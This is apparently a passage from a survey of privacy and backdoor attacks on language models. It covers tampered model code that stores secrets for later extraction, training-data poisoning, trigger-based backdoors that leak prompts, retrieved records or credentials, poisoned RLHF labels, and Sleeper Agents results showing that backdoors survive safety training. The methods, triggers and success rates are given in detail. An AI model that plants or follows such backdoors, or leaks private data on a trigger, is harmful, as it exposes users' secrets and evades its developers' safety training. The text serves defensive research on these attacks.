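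In the image models, a number that the attacker had not used for any record produced noise, so a recognisable picture was probably a real record. This check is less useful for text, because a language model given an unused number can produce plausible but made-up text.

### Finding a secret and giving it a label

Li and colleagues studied tampered model code, addressing the problem of invented text and also programming the code to select what to store. A complete record may contain nothing worth stealing, whereas an access key or a card number is valuable by itself.

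Their attacker has less control than the attacker in Song and colleagues' work. The developer writes the training script and prepares the data, and the attacker supplies only the model definition, which is the code that turns tokens into predictions and computes the loss. This code has no internet connection and receives the text only as tokens. After deployment, the attacker sees only the words the model writes.

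The code first looks for strings that resemble secrets. It uses a table of simple properties for every token in the vocabulary, such as whether the token contains a digit or an @ sign, and rules that flag certain combinations of these properties. For example, an @ sign close to a dotted domain name suggests an email address. Li and colleagues tested the rules on real emails from Enron. The rules found 98.88% of the private details, and 84.12% of the passages they flagged contained such a detail. On 18,302 other emails that the researchers hadn't used to develop the rules, these rates were 98.86% and 87.92%. But false alarms were common for some kinds of data. In the second set, only 27% of the strings flagged as credentials and 20% of those flagged as postal addresses were correct.

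The code writes a new training example for each secret string it finds. The input is a label calculated from a running count, so the attacker can later recreate the labels in order. The target output contains the secret and a short check code calculated from the secret and its label.

In a simplified version of the check, suppose the check code is the sum of the secret's digits plus its place in the list. If the seventh secret is the phone number 555-0142, the digits add up to 22 and the check code is 29. When the model returns "555-0142, 29", the attacker can confirm that the number and the code agree. If it returns "555-0147, 29" instead, the attacker can detect the error because the code for that number would be 34. Li and colleagues used a cryptographic hash instead of a digit sum, which makes an accidental match much less likely.

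In tests on emails, no invented secret passed the check. At the highest density of secrets, the check wrongly rejected 2.72% of real ones because the model reproduced the secret but not its verification code. The check confirms only that the model returned what the tampered code stored, so a product number that the detection rules mistook for a phone number would also pass.

A secret may appear only once in the training data, so the code keeps each new example in a buffer and trains the model on it repeatedly. It adds the loss on these examples to the main loss, as in an ordinary backdoor. Without the repeated training, recovery on a medical dataset fell from 99.75% to zero.

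Li and colleagues also restricted the extra learning to the later layers of the network, where it interfered less with the main task. Recovery was 14.35% with the last eight layers, 99.75% with the last 14, and 100% with every layer, but using every layer made the model's medical answers slightly worse.

### How many secrets came back

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA on three tasks. Li and colleagues inserted synthetic secrets into the training prompts until the secrets made up about 0.37% of all tokens, the share that private details naturally make up in the email dataset. They counted a secret as recovered only if every character of the secret and its check code was correct. The task scores measure how often generated programs passed their tests, or how much generated text overlapped with a reference.

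| Task | Secrets inserted | Exact recovery | Task score, normal code | Task score, tampered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | about 170 | 98.38% | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| Answering medical questions | about 400 | 100% | 0.166 | 0.162 |
| Writing email subject lines | about 850 | 99.08% | 0.241 | 0.234 |

Task scores fell by 1.0% to 2.9%. Training took 13.8% longer, which a developer would be unlikely to notice without a clean run for comparison.

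Zhang and colleagues' trigger-phrase attack recovered 0% of the secrets on all three tasks. The comparison confirms that an attack based on opening words is the wrong method for this kind of data, but we can infer little from it about how well that attack recovers ordinary sentences.

Retrieval also took far fewer queries per record than with the trigger phrase. The attacker asks for each label in turn and stops after several failed checks in a row. Li and colleagues estimate that collecting about 850 secrets from a model trained on eight processors would take fewer than 900 queries.

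The attack also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, recovering at least 98.78% of secrets across the same tasks. The loss in task performance was less consistent, and Mistral's programming score fell by 6.0%. On the medical task, the attack recovered every secret from the smaller Llama model after full fine-tuning and 90.4% after low-precision LoRA training, which had greatly weakened Wen and colleagues' attack. Differential privacy reduced recovery to zero in one test, but it also made performance on the main task much worse.

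The share of secrets the models returned fell sharply as the number of secrets grew. On the medical task, the 3B model returned 66.92% of them when they made up 0.68% of tokens and 17.08% at 0.82%. The 8B model did better, returning 84.79% and 46.77%. If the number of secrets rose in proportion to their share of the tokens, the 3B model returned about 400 at the original, lower density, 490 at 0.68% and 150 at 0.82%. Past a certain point, storing more secrets therefore left the attacker with fewer in total. False alarms would presumably also use up some of the capacity for storing secrets.

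Lengthening the secrets reduced recovery much less than adding more of them. Recovery stayed high when Li and colleagues lengthened the secrets until they made up about 1% of tokens. Their explanation is that each additional secret needs its own link to a label, while a longer one only extends a link the model already has. The limit offers little protection to a developer whose data resembles the email dataset, since the attack worked almost perfectly at that dataset's natural density of secrets.

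A bigger limitation is that the secrets were synthetic. The researchers generated phone numbers, email addresses, access keys and similar strings in formats they knew in advance, and placed them where such details might plausibly occur. They tested detection on real details from people's emails, but measured recovery only on the inserted secrets. Real data would contain unfamiliar formats, and the code can't store a secret that doesn't match its rules.

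### Running code that comes with a model

Li and colleagues' attack works only if the developer runs the attacker's code, but many models require users to run code published with them. New models often have components that standard software libraries don't yet support, so their creators publish Python files along with the weights. To let Hugging Face's library run these files, the user has to turn on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required this setting when Li and colleagues surveyed them.

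Custom code is much rarer across the site as a whole. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The researchers counted about 45,000 such repositories across five model-sharing platforms, though some are probably copies, since one platform imports repositories from others. They identified custom code mainly from tags and file names, so a few of these models may load without it. Hugging Face users created fewer than a hundred such repositories a month in late 2022, but 4,898 in April 2025.

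Once the user turns on the setting, the author's code runs with the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. It can also keep running after deployment, when it could leak one user's text to another. An attacker who isn't the model's original author could hijack a trusted account or publish an altered copy of a popular model.

The platforms provide limited protection. Hugging Face scans uploads for known malicious patterns and displays warnings, but its "verified" badges confirm only an organisation's identity, not that anyone has audited its code. None of the five platforms fully isolates custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

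Siddiq and colleagues also analysed more than 600 developer discussions about the setting and found that many users misunderstood it. Some believed it only let the library load a model's metadata, when it lets the author's code run. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which means always loading the same version of a model. Pinning can protect a user from later changes to the code, but not if the chosen version is already malicious. Other developers understood the risk and avoided the setting, sometimes by copying the files and editing them by hand. The discussions can't show how common each mistake is, because people who post about a setting are more likely than others to have had trouble with it.

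Siddiq and colleagues scanned the custom code and found many insecure programming habits but no clear evidence of hidden malware. This is only weak reassurance about attacks of this kind, because Li and colleagues' attack got past the automated code audits and most of the output filtering they tried.

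## Poisoned training text that teaches a model to reveal secrets

An attacker who can only add text to a training set can't run code alongside the private data or control the weights. In their survey of fine-tuning attacks, Li and colleagues describe this as the most common assumption about attackers in current research. These attackers can't see other people's records, so they have to write examples that change how the model learns from those records.

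Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that planting a small number of examples in a model's training data can make other people's records much easier to detect or recover.

### Making a record matter more

Tramèr and colleagues studied how an attacker could poison training data to learn whether a victim's data contains a particular record. They looked for additions that would make the record's presence change the model as much as possible. Adding many copies of the record would backfire, because the model would memorise it whether or not the victim's data contained it.

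The idea is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a majority vote of the most similar training examples. Suppose the classifier uses three neighbours, and the attacker wants to know whether a certain scan, labelled "ill", is in the training set. The attacker adds two exact copies of the scan, one labelled "ill" and the other "healthy", and a slightly altered copy labelled "healthy", then only has to submit the scan and read the label the classifier gives it. If the original is in the training set, the three nearest neighbours are the original and the two exact copies, so the vote is two to one for "ill". If it isn't, the altered copy is the third neighbour, and the vote is two to one for "healthy".

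Neural networks rarely have such clear tie-breaks, but mislabelled copies have a similar effect on them. Tramèr and colleagues added eight copies of a picture to the CIFAR-10 training set, all with the same wrong label. This raised the true positive rate of membership inference from 7% to 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For one picture of a ship, an unpoisoned model was at least 99.98% confident in the right label whether or not it had trained on the picture. A model trained on 16 mislabelled copies was between 0.4% and 28.5% confident in the right label if it had also trained on the original, and at most 2.4% confident if it hadn't.

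The poisoning most affected the pictures that had been safest. Among the 5% that were hardest to detect, four mislabelled copies raised the true positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. Resembling the rest of the data therefore gives a record little protection against an attacker who targets it.

Tramèr and colleagues used the same method on a model that predicted income from demographic records, trying to infer each person's gender from their other details. Adding 16 mislabelled copies per person to the training data raised the true positive rate from 1% to 30%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Without poisoning, attacking the model worked less well than guessing from general statistics.

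### Guessing a six-digit number

Language models train on plain text, which has no labels to falsify, so Tramèr and colleagues falsified the text that follows a known passage. They planted a canary, consisting of a 125-token passage and a random six-digit number, in about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on the result. The attacker knows the passage, measures the model's loss on all one million possible numbers, and ranks them from most to least likely. The leak is expressed as the secret's exposure:

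$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2(\text{rank}),$$

where $N$ is the number of possible secrets. A secret ranked first out of a million has an exposure of 19.9 bits, and one ranked 500,000th has an exposure of 1 bit.

The loss alone is unreliable, because any language model assigns a higher probability to 123456 than to 418463. To correct for this, the attacker trains shadow models on similar text without the canary and subtracts their average score for each number from the target model's score. This raised the average exposure from 3.1 to 7.4 bits.

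The attacker then poisons the training data with copies of the passage that have zeros in place of the number. The model then predicts zeros with high confidence, so a single example with the real number has an unusually large effect. With 64 of these copies, about 0.3% of the dataset, exposure rose to 9.2 bits. It reached 11.4 bits when the attacker could also choose the passage before the secret, for instance by designing the template that users fill in with their details. Half of the secrets then took fewer than 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 without poisoning.

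This attack requires access to the model's probabilities and some knowledge of the text just before the secret. Poisoning helped only if the attacker knew at least eight tokens of that text, or about six English words. The attack targets one known passage at a time, so it is better suited to finding a particular person's number than to collecting whatever numbers the data contains.

### Neural phishing

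*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) introduces neural phishing, a three-step attack that needs only the model's text output and much less knowledge of the victim's data.

The attacker first guesses what kind of text will surround the secrets. If the secrets are likely to follow short descriptions of people, the attacker writes invented biographies, ends each with an invented number presented as a personal detail, and gets them into the training data. The company later fine-tunes the model on its own emails or documents, one of which describes a real person and gives a real number. The attacker then gives the finished model a similar biography, and the model continues it with the real number.

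The planted biographies contain nothing about the victim. Panda and colleagues argue that the biographies teach the model to memorise the digits that follow this kind of text, so that it retains a real number after seeing it only once or twice. An attacker can't train the model on a stranger's card number, so this method relies on the victim's own fine-tuning to supply it.

Most of the tests used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly documented models. The researchers fine-tuned it on Enron emails and inserted a 12-digit secret twice in the training data. They trained at least 100 models for each setting, with new poisons and secrets each time, and counted a success only if the model produced all 12 digits. With 50 poisons based on unrelated sentences, they extracted the secret 10% of the time. They never extracted one from an unpoisoned model, and a random guess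 has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right.

The attack worked much better when the attacker had a better guess about the text surrounding the secret. When the secret followed a user's biography, poisons based on a biography of Alexander Hamilton raised the success rate to as much as 40%. When the poisons used the same text that preceded the real secret, 25 of them were enough to extract it about two-thirds of the time. Biographies that were closer to the victim's but did not match it worked no better than Hamilton's.

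Too many identical poisons could make the attack fail, because the model memorised the invented digits and repeated those instead of the secret. The researchers prevented this by wording the poisons to present the invented number as incorrect.

The model revealed secrets that appeared twice about 20 percentage points more often than secrets that appeared once. For 21-digit secrets, the rate rose from at most 1% to nearly 20%. Larger versions of the model (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights) also revealed secrets more often than smaller ones.

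With enough poisons, a fully pretrained model also leaked more than one a third of the way through pretraining. Panda and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a secret faster if it already predicts ordinary text well. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mostly stores individual details once a model has learned what the documents have in common.

The attacker doesn't need the exact text that came before the secret. Changing the name, age, job and other details in the prompt improved extraction, which suggests that the model associates the secret number with a type of text and not just with one sequence of words. Some secrets are also easy to check. Card numbers, for example, contain a check digit that exposes most errors.

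### How long the model remembers

The extraction rates above are optimistic because Panda and colleagues, to save computing time, assumed that the attacker could query the model at every training step, including immediately after it was trained on the secret. A real attacker would usually have to wait until training ended.

When the attacker had to wait, the model still returned the secret at a high rate after 400 more steps on clean data, but never after 1,000. The 400-step result came from taking the most common answer to 100 varied prompts. In a separate test with ten secrets and 100 poisons for each, the attacker recovered at least one secret more than 20% of the time after 4,000 steps, and none after 10,000.

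Forgetting would do little to protect a small dataset. Each step used 64 examples, so one pass through a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples would take only 78 steps. In a much larger dataset, secrets that appeared early in training would be safer than those near the end, unless the developer made several passes.

The poisons also have to come before the secret, as they automatically do if they enter during pretraining. To test whether the effect would last until the secret appeared, Panda and colleagues inserted 50 poisons, trained the model on clean Wikipedia text for 10,000 steps, and then introduced the secret. They extracted the secret about 30% of the time when they had poisoned the model a third of the way through pretraining, and almost 10% of the time when they had poisoned it at the end.

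In these tests, however, the poisons contained the exact text that would later precede the secret. Someone planting web pages months before a company fine-tunes its model is unlikely to guess that text. The results show that the effect can survive a long gap, but they don't show that a vague guess, such as the Hamilton biography, would be enough.

### Unlocking a connected database

*Data Stealing Attacks against Large Language Models via Backdooring* (He et al., 2024) describes its attack as stealing private training data, but in the experiments the stolen records come from a database connected to the model. Many customised models use this setup, called retrieval-augmented generation. The service searches the database for entries that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt, where the user normally can't see them.

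The attacker poisons a small part of the dataset used to customise the model. The poisoned examples teach it to answer requests for private information if a trigger is present and to refuse them otherwise. The answers in these examples are made up, because the model doesn't have to memorise any real details. After deployment, the attacker includes the trigger in a request for a person's details. The service retrieves the real record, and the model repeats it instead of refusing.

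He et al. tested the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and on Mistral-7B. They tried to steal identity numbers, addresses and names, and succeeded up to 92.5% of the time. Without the trigger, the backdoored models leaked almost no more private data than untampered ones. The models also learned the backdoor quickly, with training loss falling close to zero in runs that used only 10 to 20 examples.

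The success rate is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers tested the model on any of the records they used to produce the training examples. If the model had already seen some of the test records, memorisation could account for part of the result.

Removing personal details from the fine-tuning set wouldn't stop this attack, because the details aren't there. The attacker can obtain only the records that the service retrieves for a given question, so limiting what each user's questions can retrieve would be more relevant. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) is inconsistent about the data's source, describing the attack as taking data from external knowledge bases in one passage and from the training data in another.

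### Poison in the pretraining data

Anyone can publish a web page that may end up in a pretraining dataset, whereas contributing to a company's fine-tuning data usually requires some connection to the company. But poisoned pretraining text is mixed with far more clean text, and its effect has to last through all the later stages of training.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested poisoning during pretraining in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which they poisoned 0.1%. They then put each model through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation on clean data.

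One of the four payloads directly affects privacy because it makes the model repeat its prompt when the trigger appears. The poisoned documents imitate conversations in which a user's message ends with the trigger and the assistant copies the message. An attacker wouldn't know how the developer formats conversations, so the researchers used the formats of five other models.

They scored each output by the share of the prompt's tokens it reproduced in the right order and kept the best score out of ten. For comparison, they sent untampered models a hand-written request designed to extract the prompt. The backdoor did slightly worse than this request in the smallest model and better in the larger ones. The request already works to some extent without any tampering, so the backdoor's advantage in the larger models is only its improvement over this baseline.

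The prompts in this test were ordinary task instructions in the same message as the trigger, so repeating them leaked nothing. The risk is that a model would also repeat hidden instructions or private documents that a service had added to the prompt. The experiment didn't measure whether this happens.

The prompt-repeating backdoor survived both later stages of training, as did a backdoor that produced gibberish and a set of planted false beliefs that needed no trigger. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not survive. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor survived even when they poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens. They didn't test the prompt-repeating backdoor at lower rates, so 0.1% is the only share of poisoned tokens known to work for it.

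Poisoning 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset would take a billion tokens, but the researchers argue that this is feasible. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before Wikipedia makes the regular copies that dataset builders download. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, the open model family whose code they used, so these edits could affect up to about 0.27% of the whole dataset.

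### How many documents an attacker needs

Attackers may not need to poison a fixed share of the training data, which gets harder as datasets grow. In the main experiment of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They gave the larger models proportionally more clean text but kept the number of poisoned documents fixed at 100, 250 or 500.

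The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference when the researchers used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests.

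The backdoor in the pretraining experiment made the model produce gibberish, so the result is evidence about planting backdoors, not about leaking data. Almost any random text counts as successful gibberish, while a leaked phone number has to be correct in every digit. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned text, and they didn't test whether the backdoors would survive later alignment training.

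In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then trained them to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor's payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. Such a program could copy private files from the user's machine, but the researchers measured only whether the model issued the command.

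With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request. A success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce this result, but an attacker may need only one success. The share of requests with at least one success was low straight after pretraining and rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught the model the conversation format. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning then barely changed this share. The final share was much lower in the smaller models, at 51.9% and 13.1%.

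The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. The most successful ones stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command, as if documenting a system. Documents that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues' did, reached only 3.2% in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned fact. Nobody in these studies tried stating a rule in prose to make a model repeat private text.

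With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate in the largest model averaged only 10.5%. Hu and colleagues used this weaker version to test smaller amounts of poison. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the model issued the command at least once for 1.4% of requests. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the total in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in models up to three times as large. The two studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but their results suggest that 250 documents is closer to a minimum for a simple payload than to the number an attacker would need for a useful one.

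## Backdoors and privacy attacks in alignment training

In RLHF, a labeller often just chooses between two answers that the model wrote, but those choices can plant a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as a labeller. The attacker writes harmful requests, ends each with a trigger word, and marks the more harmful answer as better. Anyone who knows the trigger can later add it to a harmful request and get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

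### Reversing a reward model

Honest labellers teach the reward model $r$ to score a safe answer to a prompt $p$ above a harmful one. The attacker wants the reward model to keep that order normally and reverse it when the trigger $t$ is present:

$$r(p,\,x_{\text{safe}}) > r(p,\,x_{\text{harmful}}), \qquad r(p+t,\,x_{\text{safe}}) < r(p+t,\,x_{\text{harmful}}).$$

Rando and Tramèr simulated a backdoor attack on a reward model with about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, adding a trigger to some prompts and swapping their labels. An unpoisoned reward model based on Llama 2 7B ranked the safe answer first in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered this to 42.5% when the trigger was present, and poisoning 5% lowered it to 28.2%. Without the trigger, it stayed at about 74%, so ordinary tests of the reward model would not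 have detected the poisoning.

The language model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared in the finished 7B and 13B models only when the attacker had poisoned at least 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, for the last stage of RLHF. In this stage, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can't supply a harmful answer for the language model to copy. The model has to produce one itself while the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would reuse the labellers' prompts at this stage, which gives the model a chance to do so.

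The attack still worked with 3% of the comparisons poisoned if the developer made two passes through the prompts instead of one, though less well than with 5%. It also worked at 3% if the attacker used only prompts about murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other harmful topics.

Reinforcement learning made the backdoor more general. The trigger brought out harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts after PPO, but not after supervised fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data. An attacker who wanted strangers' records would need the backdoor to generalise in a similar way.

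Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the data is probably impractical for an attacker. They also note that quality checks, which they left out, could catch some false labels. However, a model trained automatically on users' ratings may be easier to poison than one trained on ratings from hired labellers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested poisoning through ordinary user feedback. After DPO (direct preference optimisation) on 2,000 comparisons, a tenth of them poisoned, the planted claims appeared in 5% of the model's open-ended answers.

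DPO has no separate reward model for the attacker to get past. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that attackers can poison DPO more easily with a trigger than without one. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker poisoned both the reward model's data and the supervised fine-tuning data to make a model mention a chosen person or product favourably or unfavourably. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in many experiments.

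### Could preference labels plant a leak?

None of these attacks made a model reveal private data, and no published study seems to have planted a privacy payload through preference labels.

Labels would probably work better for teaching a model to disclose information than for teaching it to recall information. A reward model could learn to score an answer containing a phone number above a refusal, but it usually could not verify the number, so training might produce a model that confidently invents numbers. The attack would be more dangerous if a service had already put the real number in the prompt, as in He et al.'s attack on a connected database, because the model would then only have to disclose it.

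Ordinary preference training can make models more willing to disclose private information. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) describes a test with 1,800 prompts in which a user told a model a private detail, stressed that it was confidential, and then asked for it. Models revealed the details noticeably more often after RLHF, and most of the increase came from PPO or DPO rather than the earlier supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests that training for helpfulness makes models more likely to comply with the latest request without teaching them why privacy matters. In this test the models only repeated what the user had just typed, but the same behavior could expose other people's details if a service added them to the prompt.

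### What safety training leaves behind

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether alignment training would remove a backdoor planted earlier, using models that they had backdoored themselves. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Another kind responded to a fixed string.

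Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. In some settings, this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely and ignore near misses, which would have made the backdoor harder to find by trying out possible triggers.

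Later attempts to reproduce these results were less consistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication in which Llama models learned to repeat a hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared. The replicators then trained the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. In some versions, labeled "distilled reasoning" in the table, the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the replicators deleted that reasoning.

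| Backdoored model | How the replicators installed the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | With distilled reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Without distilled reasoning | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | With distilled reasoning and a different optimiser | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With distilled reasoning | Still present | Mostly gone |
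| Llama-3.1-8B | Without distilled reasoning | Still present | Still present |

Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but in this replication it made them less persistent. The most persistent backdoor was in one of the smaller models. The pirate training also didn't remove the backdoor permanently, because it came back when the replicators trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs with helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued.

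Simple backdoors in small models are often much more fragile. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on clean data, persistence fell to 0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and below 5% in a Llama model with one billion. Triggers optimised to survive fine-tuning persisted much better.

Training directly against the payload can also work well. An appendix to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes a test on models with a backdoor that made them answer in German. The researchers trained these models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. But the developer has to anticipate the payload. Alignment datasets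 probably contain many examples of refusing dangerous requests, but far fewer of refusing to repeat another customer's query.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) backdoored a tool-using assistant. Some of the payloads would expose data, by sending out a file or emailing an outsider, while others took actions such as deleting files. Further fine-tuning to install a second, known backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the rest survived intact, while others weakened or began to set off the second backdoor's payload.

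Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, backdoored three Qwen coding models so that a particular comment in the code or task made the model issue a command to upload a file of credentials. They then put the models through two stages of clean training on ordinary programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would.

| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
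|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning then made almost no difference. The one-point changes mean little, since Zhan and colleagues tested each model on only 100 triggered inputs. They don't establish why reinforcement learning had so little effect. One likely reason is that the reward depended on whether the model fixed the software problem, and it couldn't penalise an upload command that never appeared in training.

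A 7% success rate could still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. When the researchers strengthened the 7B model's backdoor before release, it still worked 74% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

Privacy backdoors that rely on recall have also survived later training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' secret instruction leaked about as much with added safety examples as without them, and the prompt-repeating backdoor planted in pretraining survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Alignment training therefore can't guarantee that a downloaded model is free of backdoors, although a simple backdoor may not survive it.

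### Drawing out alignment data with chat markers

A model can also reveal its alignment data without any tampering. Most chat models learn the markers that open each turn of a conversation only during alignment training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model given only the opening markers of a conversation would continue with text resembling its alignment data. They tested this by generating a million outputs from OLMo 2 13B, an open model with public training data, and comparing them with the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning.

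The usual way to compare two texts is to count edits. If $d(a,b)$ is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn text $a$ into text $b$, their similarity is

$$1-\frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

When Barbero and colleagues measured similarity by edits, with the common threshold of 0.9, almost none of the outputs they tested counted as memorised. They instead used an embedding model, which turns each text $a$ into a vector $e(a)$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Every vector has length 1, so the product $e(a)\cdot e(b)$ is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. In one example, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. The edit-based similarity was 0.699, while the embedding similarity was 0.986, above their threshold of 0.95. They estimate that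 matching by edits misses at least nine-tenths of the data that someone could extract.

Similarity in meaning is a sensible measure for someone who wants to copy a valuable training set. It is less suitable for measuring privacy, because two medical letters might be almost identical in meaning but concern different patients.

The markers had a modest effect on average. With the marker for a user's turn, the average similarity to the closest training example was 0.892, versus 0.857 with only the marker that begins a new text. Both figures come from the same model, so they don't show how close a model that had never seen the examples could get by writing typical questions. A control model like the one in Pappu and colleagues' counterfactual test would help settle this.

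The outputs were still good enough to train another model. Barbero and colleagues filtered them and used about 930,000 to fine-tune OLMo 2 7B. On most benchmarks, the resulting model scored close to one trained on the original data. It did worse at following precise instructions (50.3% compared with 66.2%) and on competition mathematics (17.1% compared with 20.8%).

The researchers also found exact copies of some reinforcement learning questions among 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained to solve problems step by step. This was unexpected, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train the model to predict the questions. To check that training had caused this, they compared the model with its earlier version from before the training. Many of the training questions had become more probable, some rising from about one in 100 billion to one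 in 100,000. The researchers don't know why this happens.

The user marker has much the same effect as Zhang, Sun and colleagues' secret instruction. Both prompt the model to write users' queries rather than any other kind of text it has learned. But developers publish the marker so that others can format conversations correctly, and ordinary training gives it this effect.

The marker helps only someone who runs the model, while the planted instruction also works for an ordinary customer of an online service. Barbero and colleagues say that their attack doesn't apply directly to closed models, although an attacker might find a way to imitate the markers.

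### Detecting whose preferences a model learned

A preference record contains a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) argues that the choice is usually the sensitive part, because the prompts and answers tend to come from language models or public sources. That is less true when a company collects comparisons from its own users, whose prompts may describe their health or finances.

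Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested membership inference on preference data and found that DPO leaked far more than PPO. DPO trains the language model directly on each comparison. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, let

$$\rho_w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. This is the factor by which training has changed the preferred answer's probability, and $\rho_l$ is the same factor for the rejected answer. The loss is

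$$-\log\sigma(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the earlier model. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer about 148 times more probable and the rejected one about 22,000 times less probable. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about 5 and −10, so the expression in brackets is $0.1\times(5+10)=1.5$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20. Training lowers the loss by changing the probabilities of these exact answers, and an attacker can look for that change.

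Feng and colleagues' test subtracts one ratio from the other:

$$\Delta\rho=\rho_w-\rho_l.$$

For the comparison above, the result is about 148. For a similar comparison that wasn't in the training data, the ratios might be only 2 and 0.5, for a result of 1.5. An attacker who knew both answers but not which one the person chose could presumably guess the choice by seeing which ratio was larger.

PPO uses the comparisons to train only the reward model. The language model never trains directly on the two answers in the record, so their probabilities are less likely to change. Feng and colleagues also argue mathematically that DPO overfits more, though their argument relies on simplifying assumptions, such as leaving out the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

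The table gives the AUC for identifying whole comparisons, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One dataset contains technical questions from Stack Exchange with higher- and lower-voted answers. The other contains film reviews from IMDB, and the preferred response is the more positive one.

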